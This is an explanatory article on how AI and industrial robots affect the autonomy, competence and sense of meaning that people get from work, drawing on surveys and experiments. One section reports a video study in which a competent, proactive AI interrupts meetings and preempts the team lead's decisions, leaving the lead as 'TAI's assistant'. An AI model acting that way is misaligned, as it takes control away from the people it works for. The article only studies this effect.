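# Meaningful human work when AI can do most cognitive tasks

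## What makes work meaningful and how it is measured

Meaningful work is work that the people who do it regard as valuable, significant or purposeful. The idea goes back at least to Karl Marx, who saw labour as a source of fulfilment and thought that capitalism took away workers' control over it. Modern economists have mostly modelled work as something unpleasant that people put up with for the income. That model fits poorly with the well-known finding that losing a job does far more psychological harm than the lost income can explain. *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It* (Nikolova and Cnossen, 2020) cites a long line of earlier studies that support this finding.

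Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of the writing, analysis, programming and design that office workers and professionals used to do themselves. When AI takes over a task, the worker may lose what else she got out of doing it, whether or not she keeps her wage. To study this, researchers need to define what she got from the task and find a way to measure it.

### Three psychological needs

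Much of the research starts from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in 1985. According to the theory, people are motivated and well when what they do meets three needs.

Autonomy means acting by one's own choice. At work it includes a say over tasks, methods and pace. A copywriter has it if she decides which brief to start on and whether to talk to customers before writing. Competence is the sense of being effective and growing in skill, as when an electrician traces a fault he could not have found a year ago. Relatedness is the sense of being connected to other people and mattering to them. A care assistant has it if her colleagues cover her shift when her son is ill, and she would do the same for them.

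On Nikolova and Cnossen's reading of the theory, people are unwilling to do a job that meets none of these needs, whatever it pays, and they work for the money when a job meets them partly. Work becomes meaningful only when it meets the needs well and its purpose matches the worker's own values. If that is right, a good salary cannot restore the meaning that a job loses when the worker no longer decides or learns anything.

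### Four things that are easy to confuse

Work meaningfulness is how far a person sees their job as a whole as valuable, significant or purposeful. Task meaning is how significant or useful they find one activity. A teacher may find her job worthwhile but see no point in filling in the attendance spreadsheet. The difference matters because AI usually takes over some tasks in a job and leaves others. The two are also studied differently, since large surveys mostly cover the whole job while experimenters can vary only a single task.

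In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) had people judge slogans for a public health campaign and rate how meaningful that one task was, before and after doing it. Other experimenters infer a task's meaning from people's behaviour. In a 2008 experiment that Nikolova and Cnossen describe, Dan Ariely and two colleagues had people assemble Lego models, then either acknowledged the finished models or destroyed them. People did more work, and accepted lower pay for it, when the experimenters acknowledged the models.

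Job satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their job, and it can stay high while meaningfulness falls. Nurses and teachers often complain about their conditions but still think their work matters. Plenty of other people are comfortable in jobs they consider useless. In Nikolova and Cnossen's data, the correlation between meaningfulness and satisfaction with working conditions was 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Another problem with satisfaction is that people get used to things, so workers in objectively bad jobs may lower their expectations and report that they are satisfied.

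Intrinsic motivation is doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Somebody can enjoy the puzzle-solving in a job she believes is pointless. A related concept, internal work motivation, is feeling good after working well and bad after working poorly. *The Job Diagnostic Survey* (Hackman and Oldham, 1974) presents a questionnaire that measures this, among other things, and was designed for employers who wanted to reorganise jobs. A surgeon might have strong internal work motivation without enjoying a long operation.

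The differences are easier to see in the wording that researchers put to people.

| What researchers want to know | What people respond to | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Work meaningfulness | "You have the feeling of doing useful work" (never to always) | Nikolova and Cnossen |
| Work meaningfulness | "Most people on this job find the work very meaningful" (disagree to agree) | Hackman and Oldham |
| Task meaning | A request to rate the meaning of one activity, before and after doing it | Nikolova and colleagues |
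| Job satisfaction | "People on this job often think of quitting" (agreement lowers the score) | Hackman and Oldham |
| Internal work motivation | "My opinion of myself goes up when I do this job well" | Hackman and Oldham |

### How much the three needs explain

Nikolova and Cnossen tested the theory on data from the European Working Conditions Survey, using 48,420 employees in 30 countries interviewed in 2005, 2010 or 2015. They built a 0-to-100 index of meaningfulness from two questions, about the feeling of doing useful work and the feeling of work well done. The typical employee scored about 90, which leaves the index little room to separate a good job from a very good one.

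The autonomy questions were about whether people could choose the order, method and speed of their work, judge its quality themselves, take a break when they wished and apply their own ideas. The competence questions were about having the right skills, solving unforeseen problems alone and learning new things. Only two questions covered relatedness, and they were about help and support from colleagues and from the manager.

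The three needs account for roughly 12 percent of the variation in how meaningful people find their work. The headline figure of about 60 percent is their share of the variation that the statistical model explains, which is 20.5 percent of the total. Twelve percent is respectable for a survey of this kind, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The correction does not change the comparison with pay, because both shares are calculated from the same total. Income and benefits together accounted for less than half a percent of the explained variation. Adding job insecurity, career prospects and working hours brought the share to about 13 percent, and the three needs accounted for about 4.6 times as much. Relatedness contributed the most of the three. An employee who scored ten points higher on relatedness scored about 1.7 points higher on meaningfulness, compared with 1.3 points for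 autonomy and 0.4 for competence. People who thought they might lose their job within six months scored about 3.5 points lower on meaningfulness than otherwise similar people who did not.

Competence may matter more than its last-place ranking suggests. Answers to the three questions that measure it were not very consistent with each other (reliability was 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for autonomy and 0.73 for relatedness), and a noisy measure tends to make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

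Nikolova and Cnossen are clear that their results are correlations, so these figures don't show that giving people more autonomy would make their work more meaningful. People who care about meaning probably seek out jobs that offer autonomy and good colleagues. The near-zero figure for income is also limited, because everyone in the sample had a job. It shows that better-paid employees did not find their work more meaningful than worse-paid ones, but it is very little evidence about people with no wage at all.

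### Doing good as a fourth source

In *Autonomy, Competence, Relatedness, and Beneficence*, Martela and Riekki (2018) proposed beneficence, the sense of making a positive contribution to other people's lives, as a fourth source of meaningful work. The other three needs don't quite cover this feeling. A hospital cleaner on the night shift may hardly speak to a colleague and still know that patients are safer because of her.

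Martela and Riekki surveyed 594 employees in Finland, 342 workers in India and 373 in the United States. Participants rated four statements each for autonomy, competence, relatedness and beneficence, such as "At work, I feel capable at what I do" for competence. Martela and Riekki then tested how much adding beneficence to the other three improved their predictions of meaningfulness. The explained share of the variation rose from 50 to 61 percent in Finland, but only from 59 to 62 percent in India and from 69 to 71 percent in the United States. Autonomy, relatedness and beneficence each made a separate contribution in all three countries. Competence did so in Finland and India but not in the United States.

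These percentages are several times larger than the European ones, probably in part because of the questions. Martela and Riekki asked about feelings throughout, and some of their statements mean nearly the same thing. One of the three Finnish items for meaningfulness was "Our work community does something valuable", while an item for beneficence was about having a positive impact on the people around one. People who agree with the first will tend to agree with the second, regardless of whether one causes the other.

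*What makes work meaningful* offers better evidence on that point. It surveyed the same workers in Chile three times and found that autonomy and beneficence predicted how meaningful they later found their work, even after controlling for how meaningful they had found it at the start and for the other two needs. The sample shrank from 631 to 148 over the study, so the result is weaker than the design would suggest. It is still what one would expect if autonomy and beneficence contribute to meaning.

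Studies agree much less on the ranking of the sources than on the list. Relatedness came first in the European survey, beneficence in Finland, and autonomy in India and the United States. Some of this variation must come from what the researchers measured, since Nikolova and Cnossen had no separate measure of beneficence among their predictors. Only autonomy was a substantial factor everywhere. It also seems to explain why people higher up in an organisation find their work more meaningful. In Martela and Riekki's American sample, the advantage of rank was mostly explained by the greater autonomy that came with it.

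### The job characteristics model

Self-determination theory is about what people need. An employer who is about to bring in new software would rather know which features of a job to protect, and for that there is an older tool. Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, singled out five features:

- Skill variety is how many different skills and talents the job calls on.
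- Task identity is how far the worker completes a whole piece of work, from beginning to end, with a visible outcome.
- Task significance is how much the job affects the lives or work of other people.
- Autonomy is freedom in scheduling the work and choosing how to do it.
- Feedback is how clearly the work itself shows the worker whether she is doing it well.

Each feature is supposed to matter through its effect on the worker's state of mind. Variety, identity and significance make the work feel meaningful, autonomy makes her feel responsible for the result, and feedback lets her know the result. She is motivated when she learns that she personally has done well at something she cares about. She loses that satisfaction if any part is missing, for example if she does important work but never hears how it turned out.

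Hackman and Oldham turned this into a single number, the motivating potential score. With every feature rated from 1 to 7, the formula is:

Score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

The score is the average rating of the three features that contribute to meaningfulness, multiplied by the ratings for autonomy and feedback. A job weak in one of the three features can therefore make up for it with another, but a very low rating for autonomy or feedback greatly lowers the score. Scores range from 1 to 343.

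A hypothetical copywriter at an advertising agency researches the product, finds the angle, writes the text and revises it with the client. She rates her job 6 for skill variety, 6 for task identity, 5 for task significance, 6 for autonomy and 5 for feedback. The first three ratings average 5.67, and 5.67 × 6 × 5 gives a score of 170.

Then the agency has AI write the first drafts, and her job is to choose the best one and edit it. She uses fewer of her skills, so variety drops to 3. She no longer writes an advertisement from start to finish, so task identity also drops to 3. Autonomy drops to 4 because many of the choices are already made in the drafts she receives. The advertisements reach as many people as before and she still learns how they perform, so significance and feedback stay at 5. The average of variety, task identity and significance is now 3.67, and multiplying it by autonomy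 and feedback (3.67 × 4 × 5) gives a score of 73.

Her score has fallen by 57 percent. The loss of variety and identity alone would have left it at 110, and the loss of autonomy alone at 113. Because the formula multiplies these factors, two moderate losses combine into a severe one. If the agency let her write the brief for the AI and decide when to ignore its drafts altogether, and her autonomy went back to 6, her score would recover to 110 with the AI still in place.

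Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 different jobs at seven organisations, and compared the official score with a plain sum of the five ratings. The plain sum correlated slightly more strongly with internal motivation (0.51 versus 0.46), general satisfaction (0.52 versus 0.49) and satisfaction about personal growth (0.67 versus 0.63). Multiplying the ratings, which is the distinctive part of the formula, therefore did not improve the correlations. Hackman and Oldham considered the differences too small to matter in practice and noted one likely cause, that multiplication also compounds the errors in people's ratings.

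The copywriter's plain sum falls from 28 to 20, a drop of 29 percent, which is about half the 57 percent drop in her official score. Both scores indicate that her job has become less motivating, but neither justifies a claim that she has lost that percentage of her motivation.

Task identity had almost no separate connection with how meaningful people found their work, whereas skill variety and task significance had clear ones. If that holds for copywriters, no longer starting from a blank page hurts them less than losing the chance to use several skills. The score had a correlation of 0.52 with internal motivation among the quarter of employees who most wanted to develop at work, and 0.27 among the quarter who least wanted to. So the same change in a job may upset one copywriter badly and another only a little.

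The correlations were also weaker for outcomes not taken from employees' own questionnaires. The score correlated at only 0.24 with managers' ratings of how well people worked. Hackman and Oldham suspected that some of the stronger correlations came from asking the same people about their jobs and their feelings on the same form.

Given what Nikolova and Cnossen found, the score's most serious gap is perhaps that it leaves out colleagues. Hackman and Oldham's questionnaire includes a scale for dealing with other people, but their formula doesn't use it. If the copywriter used to argue over drafts with an art director and no longer discusses them with anyone, her score stays at 73.

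### What AI could do in 2026, and how much people used it

The copywriter's new job was technically possible well before the end of 2026. That July, Nikolova and colleagues described generative AI, which produces new text, images or video, as better than people at many tasks, including writing, coding and competition mathematics. They also called its abilities uneven, since systems that could win a gold medal in mathematics could not reliably tell the time. By December the best systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

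Use at work lagged well behind. In January and February 2026, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries for *Mind the Gap*, asking, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In the United States, 43 percent said yes, compared with 32 percent in the six European countries. But the same research team found that generative AI accounted for only 5.2 percent of American work hours. Nikolova and colleagues report this figure along with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 percent for the European countries. If Americans who use AI work about the same hours as everyone else, 5.2 percent of all hours is about 12 percent of theirs, or nearly five hours in a forty-hour week.

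Later American data show the same pattern. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that in more than 80 percent of occupations at least a fifth of workers used AI, but that at least half used it in only 40 percent of occupations. AI exposure, meaning how far AI could do or assist with the tasks of a job whether or not it does, is therefore a poor guide to how any particular worker spends the day. Two people with the same job title may work as differently as the copywriter did before and after the change.

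Bick and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound because people may not notice AI built into other products, such as the summaries above search results. The January survey also predates any changes from the agents of late 2026. Even so, Americans who answered questions about job satisfaction or meaning in early 2026 were describing jobs in which AI took up, on average, about two hours of a forty-hour week.

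## Autonomy: what industrial robots did to control over work

Generative AI is too new for there to be much evidence of its effects on work, but factories have used industrial robots for decades. An industrial robot is a programmable machine that grips and moves objects, for example to weld car bodies, pack boxes or load metal parts into other machines. These tasks are physical and mostly repetitive, unlike writing advertisements. But robots have already taken over part of many workers' jobs and left them with the rest, as AI may now do to others.

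Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023), in *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, tested whether industrial robots left people with less control over their work. They matched survey answers from about 26,000 workers in 2010, 2015 and 2021 with counts of robots in 14 industries in 20 European countries. In 2020, the number of robots per 10,000 workers ranged from about one in construction to 629 in the manufacture of cars and other vehicles.

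They built their index of meaningfulness from the same two questions as Nikolova and Cnossen, and their index of autonomy from only three of the earlier questions, those about choosing the order, method and speed of tasks. They scaled both indexes to have an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 10. They measured robot adoption as the number of robots an industry had added per 10,000 workers over four years.

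### Using other countries' robots as a test

A simple comparison of robot use and worker autonomy could mislead. Suppose Spanish carmakers run into trouble, put pressure on their staff and buy robots to cut costs. Workers would lose autonomy just as the robots arrived, but the pressure would be the cause.

Nikolova and colleagues dealt with this problem by using an instrumental variable, an outside influence that changes how many robots an industry buys but should not affect its workers in any other way. They used robot adoption by the same industry in all the other countries. If carmakers across the rest of Europe are buying more robots, it is probably because robots have become better or cheaper for making cars, which has nothing to do with troubles in Spain. They used the foreign figures to predict Spanish adoption, then checked whether workers had less autonomy where predicted adoption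 was higher.

Doubling robot adoption lowered workers' autonomy by an estimated 1 percent and the meaningfulness of their work by an estimated 0.9 percent. Competence and relatedness also fell, but those results were less reliable.

The method cannot rule out a shock that hits an industry everywhere at once, such as competition from low-wage countries. When Nikolova and colleagues also adjusted for how easily each industry's work could move abroad, the effects on meaningfulness and autonomy shrank by about 30 percent, and those on competence and relatedness were no longer distinguishable from zero.

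A bigger worry is that the analysis mostly compares industries with each other. It adjusts for country, survey year, occupation and other worker characteristics, but it does not give each industry its own baseline. One of the 14 industries is education and research, which has about three robots per 10,000 workers. Teachers may find their work more meaningful than car factory workers do for reasons that long predate robots, and the estimated effect of robots could include some of that difference. The instrumental variable doesn't solve this, because car factories have more robots than schools do in every country.

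Within each industry, average meaningfulness and autonomy stayed fairly stable between 2010 and 2021, even as robots multiplied. This makes a large effect unlikely, but it does not refute the finding, because small effects would hardly show up in such averages.

### How large the loss was

Nikolova and colleagues illustrate their findings with the food and drink industry, which had 74 robots per 10,000 workers in 2020. They estimate that catching up with the vehicle industry's 629, an increase of 750 percent, would lower meaningfulness by 6.8 percent and autonomy by 7.5 percent. They call the decline "staggering" in *Robots make your work less meaningful*, a Brookings summary for general readers.

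Both figures are simple multiplications. In the study's results, a 1 percent increase in robot adoption lowers meaningfulness by 0.009 percent and autonomy by 0.010 percent. Multiplying by 100 gives the effect of doubling, and multiplying by 750 gives the illustration:

Meaningfulness: 750 × 0.009 = 6.75 percent

Autonomy: 750 × 0.010 = 7.5 percent

This straight line does not fit the statistical model behind it. The model uses something close to the logarithm of robot adoption, so every doubling has about the same effect, whether from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. An increase from 74 to 629 is just over three doublings, which in the model lowers each index by about one point out of 50 (0.459 × ln 8.5 = 0.98 for meaningfulness, and 0.501 × ln 8.5 = 1.07 for autonomy). One point is 2 percent, less than a third of the published figures.

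The illustration also compares how many robots the two industries have, but the model uses how many they add. Between 2016 and 2020, the food industry added about 20 robots per 10,000 workers and the vehicle industry added about 171, or 8.6 times as many. Moving the food industry to the vehicle industry's pace would therefore also lower autonomy by about one point.

Extrapolating in a straight line gives an implausible result for mining. The number of robots there rose by 2,600 percent between 2005 and 2020, which by the same multiplication would have made miners' work 23 percent less meaningful. But mining only went from less than one robot per 10,000 workers to 11, which is very unlikely to have caused a fall that large.

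A one-point loss is a tenth of a standard deviation, which is more informative than a percentage because the researchers chose the average of 50. If they had set it at 100 and kept the same spread, the same loss would be 1 percent instead of 2. For comparison, workers in the same data who thought they might lose their job within six months scored about 2.6 points lower on meaningfulness than other workers.

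So the average loss was small, but some people could still have had large losses, because the surveys recorded which industry people worked in and not whether they ever worked with a robot. An accountant at a car company counted as just as exposed as someone on the assembly line.

### How a machine takes control away

A packer in a food factory might collect the products, check them, pack them and stack the boxes. If her employer installs a robot to do the packing, she has to keep it supplied at a steady rate, so she can no longer speed up before lunch or leave an awkward batch until later. She is also left with only the tasks the robot can't do, such as placing items where it can reach them and clearing jams. Since she no longer follows an order from start to finish, she has fewer chances to notice what could be done better, and less standing to suggest it.

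The same robot can affect different workers' control over their work in opposite ways. Nikolova et al. describe a study by Barrett et al. (2012) of a hospital pharmacy that installed a drug-dispensing robot. The pharmacists got their medicines faster and had more time to advise patients. Their assistants had known where every drug belonged and had fetched it themselves, but now they loaded packets into the robot, which guided them on where to put each one.

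The technicians had done much the same work as the assistants, but they gained from the change. The robot often stalled, and only technicians had permission to fix it, even though some assistants knew how. The hospital could have given the assistants permission too, so the technology did not cause that part of their loss.

Smids, Nyholm and Berkers (2020) reach a similar conclusion through philosophical analysis in *Robots in the Workplace*. They argue that robots can diminish or enhance each of the five aspects of meaningful work they identify: autonomy, purpose, social relationships, the use of skills, and recognition.

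The European surveys cannot confirm the steps in the packer's story. An earlier version of the robot study included a separate analysis of workers whose pace depended on a machine, but the 2021 survey no longer included that question. Some evidence also counts against the last steps. According to Nikolova and colleagues, Antón and two co-authors found that robots made work more intense in European regions between 1995 and 2005, but found no effect on workers' skills and discretion. This fits better with machines setting a faster pace than with machines taking decisions away from workers.

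### Who lost autonomy and who kept it

Nikolova and colleagues had data on some of the tasks people performed. The table gives the approximate effect of doubling robot adoption on different groups, in points, calculated from their estimates.

| Workers | Autonomy | Meaningfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Make repetitive hand or arm movements | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Do not make them | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Work with a computer | +0.1 | −0.3 |
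| Do not work with one | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Deal with clients, patients or pupils | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Do not deal with them | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Workers with repetitive tasks suffered practically all the loss of autonomy, and the effect on everyone else was indistinguishable from zero. People who didn't work with computers lost more autonomy than any other group, while people who worked with them lost none.

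Nikolova and colleagues interpret working with a computer as being in control of the machine. This is plausible for a technician who programs a welding robot. But the survey recorded only whether people's jobs involved computers, so the group also includes accountants, who may have kept their autonomy because robots weren't used in their work. The result is consistent with the idea that controlling a machine protects autonomy, but doesn't test it directly.

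The results for meaningfulness are harder to explain. People who kept their autonomy lost about as much of their sense of meaning as everyone else, which would be surprising if robots made work less meaningful by reducing autonomy. People who dealt with clients lost more meaning than people who didn't, despite losing slightly less autonomy.

Nikolova and colleagues suggest that people find meaning in the goals they pursue rather than in the content of their tasks. The result may instead partly reflect lasting differences between industries, which would affect an industry's accountants and assembly workers alike. The evidence on autonomy is more convincing because the workers who lose autonomy are those whose tasks robots are best at taking over.

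Even that pattern may not be permanent. The loss of autonomy was large in the 2010 and 2015 surveys but close to zero in 2021. Workers may have adapted, or learned to use the machines to their advantage. The survey had also changed. Interviewers worked by telephone because of the pandemic, and 54 percent of respondents had higher education, compared with about 30 percent in the earlier surveys. Better-educated workers had already been losing less autonomy to robots.

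### Fear and monotony as other explanations

People in jobs that machines could do tend to be less satisfied, and lost autonomy is only one possible reason. They may fear losing their jobs, or the jobs may have been dull before any machine arrived.

Schwabe and Castellacci (2020), in *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, argue that fear of automation lowers job satisfaction. In surveys from 2016 to 2019, 10,051 Norwegian workers answered the question "Do you think some of your current tasks could be done by machine ...", and 40 percent said yes. The researchers estimate that believing this lowered job satisfaction by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The effect came from workers without a university degree.

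That is a very large effect, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The question does not mention fear, and someone who would be glad to hand over her filing might also answer yes. Schwabe and Castellacci acknowledge this, but use the answer as a proxy for fear because people who said yes were also more worried about losing their jobs.

They too used an instrumental variable, the growth of robots in each worker's region and industry. This works only if robots affect satisfaction only through fear. If robots also reduce autonomy, as the European study suggests, the estimate for fear will include the resulting unhappiness. Schwabe and Castellacci reply that robots were so rare in Norway that most people had only seen them arrive at other firms. Norway had only about 1,200 robots in 2017, which supports their reply but also makes it unlikely that robots did much to shape people's fears. A typical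 difference in exposure to robots (one standard deviation) raised the share of workers who said yes by only 2.6 percentage points.

Nikolova and colleagues tested the role of fear more directly by checking whether robots did more harm to workers who expected to lose their jobs. These workers already had less meaning and autonomy, but robot adoption affected them about as much as everyone else. So fear of losing one's job, though clearly bad for people, doesn't seem to be how robots reduced autonomy.

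In *Don't Fear the Robots*, Gorny and Woodard (2020) matched several large surveys with estimates of how easily machines could do each occupation. Job satisfaction was between 0.73 and 1.85 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in automatability. They attribute most of this to the jobs themselves, which are monotonous and seem pointless to the people who do them. Monotony makes a job both easy to automate and unsatisfying, so automatable jobs tend to be less satisfying even where nobody has automated anything.

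This is the most persuasive of the three explanations for the low satisfaction of people in automatable jobs, because it applies even where there are no robots. It explains much less about what happens when a robot arrives. The job may improve if the robot takes over the monotonous part, as the pharmacists' jobs did, but it gets worse if the worker is left with only the monotonous part. Unhappiness in automatable jobs is therefore poor evidence that automation causes harm, and the same caution applies to studies that compare occupations by their exposure to AI.

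### What happens when an AI colleague takes the initiative

Nikolova and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to AI, which is likely to affect more highly skilled workers. Chatbots also give users more control over their pace than production-line robots, which keep going whether or not the worker is ready. People who use a chatbot to draft a letter still choose when to ask, what to ask for and whether to use the result, much like the workers in the European study who controlled machines through a computer.

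That protection depends on the AI waiting to be asked. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They showed 50 people four scripted videos of an office meeting in which a team lead and three colleagues discuss customer feedback and holiday plans with an AI system called TAI, in reality a loudspeaker in a decorated pot on the table. The videos varied whether TAI was competent and whether it spoke only when asked or made suggestions on its own initiative. Half the participants were supervisors in real life and answered as the team lead, while the rest answered as team members.

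Participants rated the lead's autonomy from 1 to 5 using questions from Hackman and Oldham's questionnaire. These are the average ratings by those who answered as the lead:

| | TAI waits to be asked | TAI takes the initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Less competent TAI | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| Competent TAI | 3.71 | 2.44 |

The lead's autonomy collapsed when TAI had both competence and initiative, but neither alone reduced it. The motivating potential score, which multiplies autonomy by other features of the job, fell from 50 to 22 out of a possible 125. Participants described the lead as "TAI's assistant".

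The scripts suggest why. The less competent TAI is usually wrong when it interrupts, so the lead corrects it and makes the decision. The competent TAI interrupts to finish the lead's sentences and is right each time, which leaves the lead nothing to decide. If this holds in real offices, better AI will make the problem worse, because people will lose their reasons to overrule it.

The experiment can't establish that it holds. Participants watched short videos and never worked with TAI. The competent, proactive version was also rude, and participants might have responded better to a polite system that sent its suggestions before the meeting. They noticed the difference in initiative more clearly when TAI was competent than when it was less competent, which probably exaggerates the contrast. The experiment also didn't measure whether the team got more done.

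A milder form of initiative may be acceptable. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Peng and co-authors compared three service robots that helped people make decisions. People thought it inappropriate for a robot to make strong assumptions about their needs and act on them. They preferred one that guessed what they needed and let them confirm the guess.

### Software that assigns and monitors work

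AI is closest to the factory robot when it manages people. Algorithmic management means using software to do a supervisor's tasks, such as assigning work, scheduling it and tracking performance. A delivery app assigns the courier's next order and route. A warehouse scanner directs the worker to the next shelf and records how long she takes to get there. Even if workers still do every task by hand, these systems can set the order, method and speed of their work, which are the three things the European surveys asked about to measure autonomy.

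There is more concern about the effects than direct evidence on them. Nikolova and colleagues list closer monitoring as one way robots might reduce autonomy, but they had no data on it. A comparative report by the European research project Untangled (2024) finds that automation may reduce autonomy, while advanced digital technologies seem to increase it, particularly for younger and older workers. Exposure to AI generally went with better work-life balance and more training, although the report also points to greater risks for medium-skilled workers. None of these findings separate the effects of software that directs workers from those of other digital technology. An analyst who uses AI to write code and a courier who takes instructions from an app both work with digital technology, so an average across them could show no harm even if the courier's job got worse.

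Experiments suggest that being given tasks by software is not always unpleasant. In a 2023 study by Hemmer and colleagues, summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, people felt more capable and more satisfied with a task when an AI decided which parts to pass on to them, whether or not they knew this. But a 2024 study by Sadeghian and colleagues found that AI made work more meaningful when it acted as a teammate and less meaningful when it acted as a superior. These results are compatible, since people may welcome help with dividing up the work as long as the software does not also judge or overrule them.

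The copywriter from the agency could have a lot of control over her work or very little while using the same amount of AI. If she asks it for drafts when she wants them, she controls the order, method and speed of her work. If the agency's software also hands her the briefs, sets a time for each one and ranks her against her colleagues, she controls very little. Her legal rights may determine whether she can challenge the ranking. If the only question about AI in a national survey were whether she uses it in her job, she would give the same answer in both cases.

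## Competence: what happens when AI does the skilled part

Even if the copywriter keeps full control over when and how she uses AI, she may lose the chance to get better at her job or to find out how good she is at it. Competence depends on which parts of the work she does herself.

### How people build competence

A trainee copywriter has to write an advertisement for hearing aids, which is a little harder than anything he has done before. He writes fifteen opening lines. His supervisor crosses out fourteen and tells him why, and he spends two days rewriting the remaining one. The advertisement runs, enquiries go up, and he has good reason to think his line helped.

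Psychologists call this a mastery experience. According to the theory behind *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI*, such experiences build self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do a particular task. The two days of rewriting also build the skill itself. Learning takes mental effort, as *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) points out, so people who perform better while practising with AI have not necessarily learned more.

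If AI writes the fifteen lines, the trainee skips the challenge and the effort. His supervisor's comments are about the AI's sentences, so he learns what she likes but not where his own thinking went wrong. If enquiries go up, he can't tell how much he contributed.

A worker who uses AI for creative tasks still practises choosing and editing, which are skills too. *The Impacts of Generative AI on the Meaningfulness of Creative Work* (2026) describes this as a shift from creation to curation. AI might also let workers try things they couldn't do before. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to more meaningful work and to creative self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's own ideas. The effect on competence depends a lot on how people use AI.

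### Copying and collaborating

Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2026) compared two ways of using AI in a preregistered experiment with 269 professionals in human resources, communications and management. Participants did two writing tasks similar to their everyday work. For the first task, one group wrote without AI, another used AI to develop their own ideas, and a third copied and pasted the AI's answers. Everyone did the second task without AI.

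Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports that copying AI output lowered psychological ownership, the feeling that the work is one's own, by nearly 20 percent compared with writing by hand. Self-efficacy and meaningfulness each fell by nearly 10 percent. People who collaborated with the AI did not differ substantially from those who wrote by hand.

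The copiers nevertheless rated their enjoyment and their satisfaction with the result up to 29 percent higher than people who wrote by hand, presumably because they had a good text after almost no work. An employer who surveyed staff at that point would have concluded that the new tool was a success.

When the copiers then had to write something themselves, their enjoyment dropped sharply, and they were 21 percent less satisfied with the outcome than people who had written without AI both times. The drop was smaller for collaborators. Yin suggests that copying makes people reluctant to go back to doing the task themselves, and also shows them that AI does it well and might replace them. The copiers' self-efficacy and sense of meaning were still lower after the second task.

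Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the experiment is good evidence that copying caused these changes. It is weaker evidence that collaborating is harmless, because an experiment with about 90 people per group can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. A smaller harm from collaborating could have gone unnoticed.

The researchers told the third group to copy, which took away their autonomy as well as the skilled work. The loss of autonomy may explain some of the lost meaning. Someone who chooses to paste in an AI's answer to a tedious email might not mind.

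A second experiment had a similar result. In *Beyond Performance*, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) had 408 people complete a task with AI or manually, and those who used AI reported less meaning and ownership. The effect was weaker among people who were satisfied with their jobs, which is a concern because dissatisfied workers probably have the most reason to hand their tasks to AI.

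### Going back to work without AI

Suqing Wu and four co-authors (2025) ran four experiments with 3,562 people to study what happens when people go back to working without AI. According to Braun's *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (2025), some participants used ChatGPT for a first task, such as reviewing a subordinate's performance, and then did a second task without it, while others did both tasks unaided.

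*Research*, an article for managers reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports that when people went from working with AI to working without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11 percent and their boredom rose by 20 percent. Both stayed about the same for people who never had AI.

Their sense of control, by contrast, was lower while they worked with AI and recovered once they worked alone. They were bored despite regaining control. One might have expected them to become more motivated, because self-determination theory treats autonomy as a source of motivation.

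Wu's team thinks the reason is that AI removes the most demanding part of a task, which is often the most stimulating. This would explain boredom during the first task, but it is less convincing for the second, where people did the demanding part themselves.

A contrast effect may explain it better. People judge an experience partly by what came just before it, so the second task may have felt slow, and its result clumsy, only because the first had been so quick and polished. In that case, any unusually easy first task would have the same effect, with or without AI. Both teams compared AI help with ordinary unaided work, so their results can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of ease.

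A contrast effect could explain why the copiers in Lee and colleagues' research became dissatisfied only when they went back to writing. But their ownership, self-efficacy and sense of meaning were already lower straight after copying, while they were still enjoying themselves, so the order of the tasks can't be the reason for those results.

### Who does the creative part

Success builds people's confidence only if they feel the work was theirs. Several studies suggest that this feeling depends on who does the creative part and whether the person or the AI goes first.

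Zhang and Amos (2026) interviewed digital artists and identified two common ways of working with AI. In prompting, the artist describes what she wants and the AI makes it. In mending, she corrects or refines what the AI has made. *When AI Does the Work*, by Nikolova and colleagues, reports that Zhang and Amos then ran three experiments in the United States, in which 157, 166 and 379 people judged descriptions of these ways of working.

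In all three experiments, people thought the work would be less meaningful with AI than if a human did everything. Lower autonomy and fewer chances to use one's skills statistically explained the difference. The effect was strongest among people who are more motivated by interest in the work itself.

The participants only imagined the work, and they may have been repeating common opinions about AI art. Still, the result for mending complicates the encouraging results on collaboration. A mender does more than copy, and she may work hard on the AI's picture, but the creative part is over before she starts, whereas the collaborators in Lee and colleagues' study contributed their own ideas.

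*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews research on writing tools in which people felt less ownership of a text when AI acted as the writer than when it acted as the editor. They felt more ownership when they worked the AI's suggestions into the text themselves than when the software inserted them automatically. In a study of postcards, people who let AI write the whole message felt little ownership but didn't name the AI as the author either, so someone can take credit for a text without feeling that they wrote it.

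Small changes to AI writing software can help people feel that the text is theirs. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) found that people felt more ownership when the software required or encouraged longer prompts. A delay when they submitted a prompt was enough to make them write more. The AI still produced the text, but people had put more of their own thinking into the prompt.

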